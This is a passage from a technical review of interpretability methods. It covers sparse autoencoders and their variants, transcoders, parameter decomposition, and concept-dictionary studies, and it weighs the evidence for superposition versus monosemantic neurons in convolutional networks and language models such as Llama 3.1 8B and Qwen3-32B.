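Here ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and b and c are learned biases. Each entry of z, together with its column of D, is a latent. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the average over activation vectors of

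‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzⱼ.

The columns of D have length 1. Without this constraint, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns, without making the code any sparser.

The encoder resembles the first step of ISTA. If the coefficients must be non-negative, that step is a linear map, a negative bias and a ReLU. An SAE stops after this step, but it can learn encoder weights that differ from the dictionary. The columns of D are candidate feature directions, and the rows of W_enc are readout directions. Garg and colleagues note some confusion about which set contains the "true" features. Neither set is wrong, since the two directions can differ for the same feature.

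Researchers choose the number of latents, usually several times the width of the layer or more, so it is not a count of the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were ever active. SAEs are also built on the assumption that each feature has a single direction, while block-sparse dictionaries allow a feature to have several.

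Several SAE variants correct faults in the basic design. One is that the L1 penalty makes active coefficients too small. If a latent has exactly the right direction and its feature has value f, the loss (f − z)² + λz is lowest when the coefficient z is f − λ/2. A gated SAE uses separate calculations to decide whether a latent is active and how large its coefficient is, and penalizes only the first. At many of the sites tested, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as basic SAEs for the same accuracy. According to Shi and colleagues, most of the gain came from better directions, and only a small part from removing the shrinkage. People did not find the latents easier to interpret.

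JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. In the pentagon example, a threshold of 0.7 returns the correct value of 2 for feature 1 and zero for the rest.

With an L1 penalty, researchers also have to use trial and error to find the λ that gives the sparsity they want. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest pre-activation values, so researchers can set the number of active latents directly. With K = 1, it also solves the pentagon example exactly. In large SAEs, many latents can stop activating and then receive no further training. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-4. To keep latents active, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary and trained inactive latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error. Only 7% of latents were inactive in their SAE with 16 million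 latents, compared with up to 90% in large SAEs without such measures. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so complex inputs can use more latents than simple ones.

Sparsity can also damage latents for general properties. Suppose one latent represents words that start with S and another represents "snake". For the word "snake", sparsity favors activating only the second latent and including the first-letter information in its direction. The first latent then fails to activate on "snake", a fault called absorption.

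Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption by training nested parts of the dictionary together. The first n₁ latents must reconstruct h on their own, as must the first n₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss sums the errors of all these reconstructions, so it penalizes early latents for leaving gaps that later, more specific ones would fill. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, this reduced a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while the share of variance explained fell by two percentage points. The nesting imposes a hierarchy that the network's own features may not have.

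Another fault is that squared error rewards reconstructing high-variance directions, whether or not they affect the network's output. End-to-end training replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the network and penalizes changes in the output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. An end-to-end SAE that was also trained to reconstruct later activations used two. Scrambling that direction at tokens after the first barely changed the network's output.

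### The cost of encoding in one pass

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an amortized approximation to sparse coding, meaning that one learned function replaces a separate calculation for each input. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that the gap cannot be zero for a one-layer encoder that has to handle all sparse combinations with at least two active features. The reason is easiest to see for non-negative features. While feature i is active, its estimate has to equal fᵢ whatever values the other features take. Its readout direction must therefore have an inner product of 1 with wᵢ and 0 with every other feature direction. With N features, the table of these inner products would be the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But vectors in m dimensions can only produce a table of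 rank m or less, and m is smaller than N in superposition. A ReLU doesn't help, because it leaves positive values unchanged.

In experiments on artificial data, O'Neill and colleagues found that more elaborate encoders inferred the coefficients much more accurately with little extra computation. Encoders with extra layers also produced more interpretable latents on GPT-2 activations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary limits SAEs in practice. They generated artificial activations from known features and left certain combinations of features out of the training data. They then trained a classifier on each method's coefficients to predict whether one feature exceeded a threshold, and tested it on the missing combinations. When FISTA had the true dictionary, accuracy was about 97% for every number of features, up to 10,000. When it used a trained SAE's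 dictionary, it did not recover the features meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong.

Sparse coding with a learned dictionary did well on small problems. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% accuracy on the missing combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. But with 10,000 features, the average correlation between its coefficients and the true feature values fell to about 0.3. So the encoder does limit recovery, but removing that limit helps little while the dictionary is wrong.

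On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the differences were small. Across eight text-classification tasks, mean accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 95.6% with probes on the raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. These tasks did not test new combinations of concepts.

Some newer encoders take several steps but keep the speed of a learned network. Vompa's version repeatedly corrects the coefficients using the remaining reconstruction error. The best procedure depended on the network. Subtracting the strongest feature first worked better in language models, where a few features on each input are much stronger than the rest. The choice of procedure mattered less in vision models, whose active features are more equal in strength.

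It's debatable whether a stronger encoder is always better. Shi and colleagues report the argument that a network may be unable to use features that only an iterative solver can find, because its layers read activations with a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. On this view, a simple encoder restricts the search to features the next layer could use. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding over several layers, so a simple encoder might miss features that the network does use. The proof does not establish that trained transformers decode this way.

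### Imitating a computation

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but does not show how a layer turns one set of features into the next. A transcoder imitates the computation itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on the feedforward sublayers of transformers, known as MLPs. A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE, but its input x is the input to the sublayer and its target is the sublayer's output:

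‖MLP(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + λΣzⱼ, with z = ReLU(W_enc x + b).

A transcoder's encoder rows are directions in the sublayer's input space, and the columns of D are directions in the sublayer's output space. The transcoder does not need a latent for an input feature that does not affect the sublayer's output.

Transcoders simplify the tracing of connections between layers. The direct contribution of latent i in one transcoder to latent j in a later one, before the ReLU, is

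zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the earlier latent's column of D and eⱼ is the later latent's encoder row. Only zᵢ depends on the input, so researchers can calculate the second factor once from the weights. The same method shows which words activate a latent directly. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring word pieces included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

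These connections describe the transcoder, and they apply to the original network only as far as the transcoder imitates it accurately. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on three language models at the same sparsity, though they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. Shi and colleagues cite a later comparison on six layers of Gemma 2 2B in which transcoders did worse. Crosscoders, a related method, share latents across several layers, so a feature that persists through the network does not need a new latent in every layer.

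### Decomposing the weights

Overlap between features also makes weights harder to interpret. To measure how strongly an earlier feature affects a later one, researchers can project the weight matrix onto the two feature directions. If other features overlap with those directions, the result also includes part of their connections. In toy models that Shi and colleagues describe, the intended connection and the accidental contributions from other features were similar in size, so no threshold could separate them.

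Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. For a weight matrix A, it looks for simple components that add up to the original,

A = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

such that only a few are needed on any one input. Each component reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The method uses the trained weights and a set of inputs on which to test which components matter. It returns pieces of computation, not a list of the features stored in a layer.

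Early versions recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including models with superposition. In the largest demonstration that Shi and colleagues cover, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) split about 28 million weights of a small language model into 38,912 components. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use, and this number barely changed when the researchers allowed half, twice or four times as many components in total, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary. However, an adversarial search found sets of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically.

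### What counts as one sample?

Probes, dictionaries and SAEs work on any collection of activation vectors, so they apply to many architectures. Researchers first have to decide what one vector represents, because this determines how many features are active per sample and what a latent can describe.

A convolutional layer with 512 channels and a 14 × 14 grid gives 196 vectors of length 512 per image. A dictionary trained on these vectors can represent a feature, such as an edge or an eye, with the same latent wherever it appears. Joining the 196 vectors into one vector of length 100,352 would give the same feature a different direction at every position. Averaging them would keep the length at 512 but combine features from the whole image into one sample, making the code less sparse.

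In a linear recurrent network, each update changes the direction of stored information, so a feature that arrived three steps ago generally has a different direction from the same feature arriving now. If the network has to remember N features for τ steps, a dictionary for its state may need N(τ + 1) directions. In image diffusion models, which remove noise in steps, features and their directions may change with the noise level, so researchers have to choose between one dictionary for all steps and separate dictionaries for different steps.

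| Architecture | One sample | What affects the number of active features |
|---|---|---|
| convolutional network | the channel values at one spatial position | the size of the image region that influences the position |
| language transformer | the vector at one token position | how much context the token has gathered from earlier tokens |
| vision transformer | the vector for one image patch, or for the token that summarizes the image | how much information attention has brought in from other patches |
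| graph network, node level | the vector for one node after a given layer | the number of neighbours and rounds of message passing |
| graph network, graph level | one pooled vector for the whole graph | the size of the graph and whether pooling adds, averages or takes the maximum |
| recurrent or state-space network | the state at one time step | how long the network retains earlier inputs |
| image generator that removes noise | the vector at one position or token, at one denoising step | the noise level, as well as the image content |

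## What has been found in convolutional networks?

Mechanistic interpretability began with convolutional image networks, and polysemantic neurons were the main obstacle to explaining them. Researchers have since found many directions in these networks that are easier to interpret than single neurons. It is harder to show that a layer holds more features than it has neurons, because in most methods for finding such directions, the researcher chooses how many to look for.

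### Why features tend to line up with channels

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter computes a weighted sum over one patch at a time, using the same weights at every position, and its outputs form one channel. A layer with 256 filters therefore has an activation vector of length 256 at every position. In studies of these networks, "neuron" and "unit" usually mean a whole channel.

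In most of the networks below, a ReLU follows each convolution and acts on every channel separately, which makes the channels a privileged basis. If two non-negative features each have their own channel, the ReLU leaves both values unchanged. After the 45° rotation from the first section, the channels instead contain 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Whenever f₂ is larger than f₁, the ReLU sets the first channel to zero and leaves only the sum, so f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1 give the same output as f₁ = 0.4 and f₂ = 0.6. A large enough bias could prevent this loss of information by keeping both channels positive, so the ReLU favors aligning features with channels but does not require it.

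Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* that neurons that are often active alone should be easier to interpret. They tested this in an early layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and found that neurons whose responses rose and fell with the rest of the layer tended to have lower interpretability scores. ConvNeXt, a more recent design, applies its nonlinearity only inside each block and adds the result to a running sum, so features in that sum should be less likely to line up with channels.

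### Counting interpretable channels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well single channels match named concepts. They combined several image datasets labelled for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, with most labels marked pixel by pixel. For each channel, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded and marked the image regions above it. They then compared these regions with the labelled regions for each of 1,197 concepts, scoring each match as the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered together.

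A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it by sharing about 8% of their area, but using other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks. People also checked the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognize places. Among the channels people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

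Bau and colleagues then tested whether other directions would look just as meaningful as the channels, which earlier work had suggested. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counted the different concepts that had a detector. The count fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and produce exactly the same outputs.

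The result is good evidence for a privileged basis but little evidence about superposition. A 256-channel layer would lose detectors when rotated whether it had 256 features, one per channel, or 1,000 features, some of them aligned with channels. The scoring also hides polysemantic neurons. It keeps only the best label for each channel and considers only the strongest activations, which can make a mixed neuron appear to respond to a single feature, as in the toy models.

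Olah and colleagues (2020) looked at the images that activated each neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, and found neurons that mixed unrelated features. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes one such neuron, which responded equally strongly to car parts and cats' paws. Superposition was a natural explanation, but Olah and colleagues had no method for separating the features.

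### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers of InceptionV1. The SAEs had between two and eight times as many latents as input channels. Gorton sampled activation vectors from ten positions in each training image, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. Each SAE processed about 5 billion vectors during training.

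The best test case was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each preferring a particular orientation. Earlier researchers had found some orientations that no neuron preferred. Some of Gorton's latents matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. Gorton checked this with artificial images of curves, systematically varying their orientation and radius, and measured each response in standard deviations of the latent's usual activity. The SAE was not trained on these images, so they are better evidence than the images that activate a latent most alone.

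The test shows that the new latents respond to curves at the missing orientations, but not that the network stores a separate feature for each orientation. Suppose a layer represented a curve's orientation θ with two features, cos θ and sin θ, along perpendicular directions. Sixteen latents spaced 22.5° apart, each active only when its inner product with the activation vector exceeded 0.95, would respond to sixteen bands of orientation. Each latent would look like a curve detector, but the layer would hold only two features in two dimensions. Block-sparse dictionaries, which researchers have also applied to InceptionV1, can represent such a family of curve detectors as one feature with several directions.

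Other latents separated the responses of polysemantic neurons. Researchers had been unable to classify one neuron in the second layer, which the SAE split into latents for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex line patterns. A neuron in a later layer responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the SAE split it into a general boundary latent and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Gorton inspected images at ten levels of activation, not only the strongest. These are selected examples, and Gorton did not measure how common they are.

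InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split one of these neurons mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. An L1 penalty can produce a combined latent even when the network has only the two separate features. If both features are active at strength 1 along perpendicular directions, the coefficients of two separate latents add up to 2, while a single combined latent can represent both with a coefficient of 1.41. So a higher penalty should favour the combined latent.

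Gorton trained two more SAEs with higher penalties and found the opposite. The combined latent's maximum activation fell, and those of the two single-curve latents rose. So the combined latent was probably a flaw in the first SAE, as Gorton suspected, and the neuron mixes two separate curve features.

### Features spread across branches

After its first three convolutional layers, InceptionV1 splits each layer into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, then joins their outputs into one activation vector. Gorton at first trained SAEs on single branches, expecting each feature to use the branch whose filter size suited it best. For the curve detectors, this was the 5×5 branch of layer mixed3b.

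Later SAEs trained on the whole of mixed3b showed that this expectation was often wrong. Gorton measured how much of each latent's positive weight was in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated latents had about 80% there, others had almost none, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. An SAE trained on one branch can therefore recover many features only partially.

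Latents were spread more widely near the end of the network. In a preliminary test on mixed5b, a late layer, only a small fraction of latents were concentrated in the 5×5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) describes a separate study of mixed5b by Gorton, which found interpretable latents within polysemantic neurons and traced a circuit from the previous layer. But a feature can be spread over many channels without being in superposition, since rotating a set of perpendicular features also spreads each one over many channels.

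Bozoukov trained TopK SAEs on the five layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as channels, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on about a billion activation vectors, the ten largest from each image. The 5×5 branches often specialized in animals. In mixed4b, many of their latents responded to animals that faced a certain way or stood in a certain part of the image. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they responded to particular kinds of animal. Colour latents in mixed4d used the 1×1 branch heavily.

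How specialized these latents appear depends on the measure. Bozoukov treats one mixed4c latent as specialized because about 40% of its norm is in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. A latent spread evenly over all channels would have 35% of its norm there, or 12.5% of its squared norm, so 40% is well above an even spread only if it refers to the squared norm.

Bozoukov also traced connections between layers by removing a latent's contribution and finding which latents in the next layer best matched the change. In one example, latents for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b both fed an animal-face latent in mixed4c, which in turn fed latents in mixed4d for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. Bozoukov calls such cases superposition across layers, but they show latents in one layer affecting latents in the next, which happens in any deep network. Superposition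 across layers would require features that a readout can recover only by combining the activations of several layers.

### Splitting one neuron's strongest responses

O'Mahony and colleagues developed a method that starts from a single neuron and applied it to a late 2,048-channel layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most, averaged each channel over all positions in each image, and grouped the resulting vectors by distance. After removing outliers and groups of fewer than five images, they averaged the vectors in each remaining group and scaled the average to length 1 to get what they call a concept vector.

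The method produced two concept vectors for a neuron that responded to apples and to sports scenes, and one for a neuron that responded to elliptical shapes. A third neuron responded to underwater scenes in general and to scuba divers in particular. The method separated these two concepts at one distance threshold and merged them at a higher one, so the number of concepts it finds depends partly on the researcher's settings.

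Eight people, three of them experts, tested concepts from the layer's first eight neurons. They always picked the image that didn't belong in a set, and they agreed with suggested labels 97% of the time. The test was small, but it suggests that the groups of images were coherent.

It gives no evidence that the network adds these concepts along these vectors. The method uses average activations that, unlike a class-mean direction, don't have the layer's overall average subtracted. Because the activations are never negative, the inner product of two such averages is positive whenever the two groups share an active channel and zero otherwise. Concept vectors are therefore expected to overlap even if the underlying features are at right angles.

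*DUNE* (2026) groups a neuron's responses by their causes. For each strong response, the method calculates how much every unit in the preceding layer contributed, then clusters these contributions without fixing the number of clusters in advance. The average of each cluster supplies the weights for a new unit that responds to one concept. Grouping by cause is closer to the network's own computation, but a single concept can have several causes, such as white fur and black fur for "dog".

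### Dictionaries smaller than the layer

Before SAEs became common, most researchers looked for concepts one image class at a time. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that their methods solve versions of the same problem. Each minimizes the reconstruction error

‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

where the rows of A are activation vectors, the columns of V are directions and U contains the coefficients. K-means, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and SAEs differ only in the constraints they place on U and V.

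Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods on the last layers of three convolutional networks, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Instability across subsets of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
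| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

NMF reconstructed activations almost as well as PCA, and its directions were much more stable. The K-means row implies that the researchers used about 20 directions per class, because each vector has one nonzero coefficient and these made up 5% of the total. Fel and colleagues point out that the combined dictionaries for all classes usually contain more directions than the layer has dimensions. With 20 directions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ResNet50 would have 20,000 directions in a layer of 2,048 channels. But this total is not a count of features, because many of the directions could be near-copies. A direction for grass, for example, would be useful for hundreds of classes.

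The best human evidence for such dictionaries comes from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*. They cut images of one predicted class into crops, passed these through a version of ResNet50 and applied NMF to the averaged activations. If a concept was hard to understand, they took the 10% of crops in which it was strongest and factorized those crops' activations in an earlier layer. To test whether the network used a concept, they randomly varied its coefficients, fed the altered reconstruction to the remaining layers and measured how much the output varied.

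Participants then looked for the odd one out among five crops, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for the refined ones. The 37 laypeople were right 61% and 67% of the time, respectively. The improvement was statistically significant only for the laypeople.

A separate experiment tested whether the concepts helped people predict a network's decisions on new images. Participants first saw examples of the network's decisions, either with or without explanations. Their accuracy in the last of three sessions was:

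| Task | No explanation | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| husky or wolf | 62.9% | 95.5% |
| types of leaf | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| red fox or kit fox | 58.8% | 49.4% |

CRAFT's concepts clearly helped with the husky images, where the network had a hidden bias, but hurt with the fox images. Since CRAFT uses far fewer directions than the layer has channels, its successes show that interpretable directions don't require superposition to be useful.

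Klindt and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on all classes together, in a layer of ResNet50 with 256 channels. Because human experiments are expensive, they scored each direction with an automatic measure of how similar its five most activating images were. In early layers, this measure predicted people's choices from an earlier experiment moderately well, reaching up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. K-means directions scored higher than those from PCA, independent component analysis, NMF or an SAE, and the SAE's directions scored higher than single neurons.

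K-means has an advantage on this test because it places its centres where activation vectors cluster, so the images nearest a centre are likely to look alike. More importantly for superposition, K-means did equally well with 128, 256 or 512 directions, so half as many directions as channels were enough to get the full improvement over neurons.

The directions were also clearer than neurons in an untrained copy of the network. Training shifted what the directions represented from simple properties such as colour towards the class of the object. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) likewise notes that neurons in a randomly initialized network may be polysemantic. Finding directions clearer than neurons is therefore not enough to show that a network learned to overlay features.

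### Do more latents than channels show superposition?

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) relates superposition to adversarial robustness in networks such as ResNet18. It argues that if networks use superposition, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should recover the underlying features. Even if this is true, finding interpretable features with an SAE does not show that a layer uses superposition, because an SAE can fill a large dictionary with interpretable latents when the layer has none.

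An SAE can learn latents for combinations of features, as the combined curve latent shows. Suppose a layer has 100 features along 100 perpendicular directions, which form 4,950 pairs. For any pair that often occurs together, a combined latent reduces the L1 penalty, so an SAE with enough latents will learn many of these combinations. The layer still has only 100 features, even though each combination can be easy to name, such as "fur next to grass", and reliably indicates something about the image.

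An SAE can be trained on a layer even if the layer's features don't outnumber its dimensions. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained one on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. That task is narrow enough that the layer may well have more dimensions than features.

A better test is whether a larger dictionary recovers more directions that the network is known to use. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) took these directions from the final layer of ImageNet classifiers, which has one weight vector per class. For each class, they found the latent direction with the largest inner product with the weight vector, then averaged these inner products over classes to get a score, where 1 means perfect alignment. They compared a TopK SAE with an archetypal SAE, whose directions must be weighted averages of real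 activation vectors.

| Number of latents | ConvNeXt, TopK | ConvNeXt, archetypal | ResNet50, TopK | ResNet50, archetypal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 8,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

On ConvNeXt, a TopK SAE with 64 times as many latents came no closer to the class directions. The SAE still did better than random directions in 2,048 dimensions, which would score about 0.07 with 512 latents and 0.09 with 32,000. On ResNet50, an archetypal dictionary with a quarter as many latents as channels did almost as well as the largest one.

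These scores are an imperfect measure of recovery, because a class's weight vector is a readout direction and not necessarily the feature's own direction. The archetypal SAE may also have an advantage, because classifiers tend to cluster each class's activations near the output, and an average of such activations will often point roughly along the class's weight vector. Still, the flat scores are a reason not to treat every additional latent as another feature of the network. Fel and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds can produce very different dictionaries.

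The same researchers also tested dictionaries on images they made, each containing four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20. They trained the dictionaries on the network's averaged activations, with exactly one latent per object in the set. For each object, they chose the latent and threshold that best predicted whether it was present. On ResNet50, the average accuracy was 81.5% for the TopK SAE and 96.3% for the archetypal SAE. The TopK result is weak, because always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set.

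Even 20 objects fit easily into 2,048 channels, so this experiment tests the recovery method, not superposition. The same design could test superposition directly if the images contained more independently varying objects than the layer has channels and a single readout recovered them all.

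## Do language models overlay features, or do single neurons carry them?

Until recently, most researchers thought the single neurons of language models were too polysemantic to study directly. In 2026 several groups found that neurons in the feedforward layers are much easier to interpret than most had thought. Their results make polysemanticity weaker evidence of superposition in those layers. The results are less informative about the residual stream, which is narrower and has no neurons.

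### Two places to store a feature

The residual stream holds one activation vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In every layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the stream. They read from and write to the stream through weight matrices that could absorb any rotation of its vectors, so the stream has no privileged basis.

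The MLP does have a privileged basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each MLP turns the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream into the activations of 14,336 neurons, with a nonlinearity acting on each neuron separately. It then projects these activations back down to 4,096 numbers. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the neuron's column in the final matrix, the MLP adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + … = Σ aᵢwᵢ

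to the stream. A neuron therefore always writes along the same direction, and only the strength and sign change.

The sign of a neuron's activation matters because many recent models use gated neurons. Their activation is SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are two linear readings of the residual stream. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u = 2 and about −5.7 if u = −2. The same neuron can therefore add its vector or subtract it, and some researchers treat its positive and negative poles as two separate units.

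### How sparse autoencoders became the standard tool

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. A dictionary of more than 4,000 latents separated features such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that artificially activating a latent changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that different models had largely the same latents. Larger dictionaries gave a finer description.

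Few individual neurons appeared interpretable. In the Anthropic study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project at OpenAI the same year rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

In 2024 Anthropic scaled sparse autoencoders (SAEs) up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and setting it to a high value made the model describe itself as the bridge. These SAEs decomposed the residual stream, not the MLP neurons, so they would still have been needed even if each neuron carried a single feature.

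SAEs became the usual starting point for work on language models, but fully decomposing a model is no longer the Anthropic team's main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a move over the past year towards research that can help safety work within 18 months.

### How many neurons does a behaviour need?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it takes fewer SAE latents than neurons to account for a behaviour. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to continue a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They measured the difference between the model's logits for the two verb forms. For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the important units and 40 to test them.

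The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on the score, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced every other unit's activation with its average. The units they kept form a circuit, whose faithfulness is

(score with only the circuit intact − score with nothing intact) / (score of the whole model − score with nothing intact).

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit accounts for the model's whole preference. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit contains every important unit.

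Earlier studies compared SAE latents with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the final projection, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. If a single neuron determines the verb, a circuit made of neurons can capture the effect with one activation. But that neuron's vector wᵢ generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit made of output coordinates needs a large share of them to reproduce the effect. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs therefore came from comparing them with an arbitrary set of axes.

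The SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, and the reason turned out to be the ranking method. Integrated gradients, the usual choice, moves an activation in steps from its value on an altered sentence, such as one with a singular subject, to its value on the original. It averages the gradient of the score over these steps, which makes it slow and noisy. A newer method, RelP, needs only one gradient:

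effect ≈ (activation on the original − activation on the altered sentence) × ∂score/∂activation.

RelP takes this gradient in a copy of the model that treats nonlinearities as fixed multiplications. SiLU, for example, multiplies g by σ(g), and RelP holds σ(g) at its value for the current sentence. When Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. This closed the gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, even though each MLP had only 14,336 neurons to choose from, while each SAE had 32,768 latents.

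The researchers also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the method picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the group for "state" did not alter the top answer. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

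Small circuits show that few neurons matter for a task, but each of those neurons could have unrelated functions elsewhere. A neuron used for both plural verbs and cooking terms would appear to be used only for plural verbs if tested on sentences about secretaries and cars. Ruling out such overlap requires examining the same neuron across all kinds of text.

### One neuron across many texts

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated how many jobs neurons have in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. Another 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls these audits preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and which activations the auditor ignores as too weak.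 For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines.

Cammarata's main argument is that concepts share a neuron because neurons start detecting related concepts during training, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. If superposition were the cause, any two features that rarely occur together could share a neuron, whatever they meant. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated features.

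This is good evidence against arbitrary packing, but related jobs are compatible with another form of superposition. A neuron that responds to both "December" and "Christmas", which overlapped in Prieto and colleagues' word experiments, may represent one broad concept or two overlapping features. We can't determine which from a description of the neuron's jobs alone.

Counting poles separately also affects the result. A layer of 14,336 neurons has 28,672 poles. If most neurons used one pole for one feature and the other for an unrelated feature, the layer would store nearly twice as many features as it has neurons, in the same opposite pairs that dominate the toy models. An audit by poles would still rate every pole as clean. It therefore matters how many neurons have a substantial role at both poles, and the 90% figure doesn't show this.

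### Are the weak activations important?

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, some neurons seemed to respond to a single feature only when they were strongly active, so audits that focus on strong activations could miss some cases where features share a neuron.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each piece of text, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If weak activations have so little effect, the difficulty of interpreting them is a smaller problem.

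Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its strong activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that clearly dominated, but some were polysemantic.

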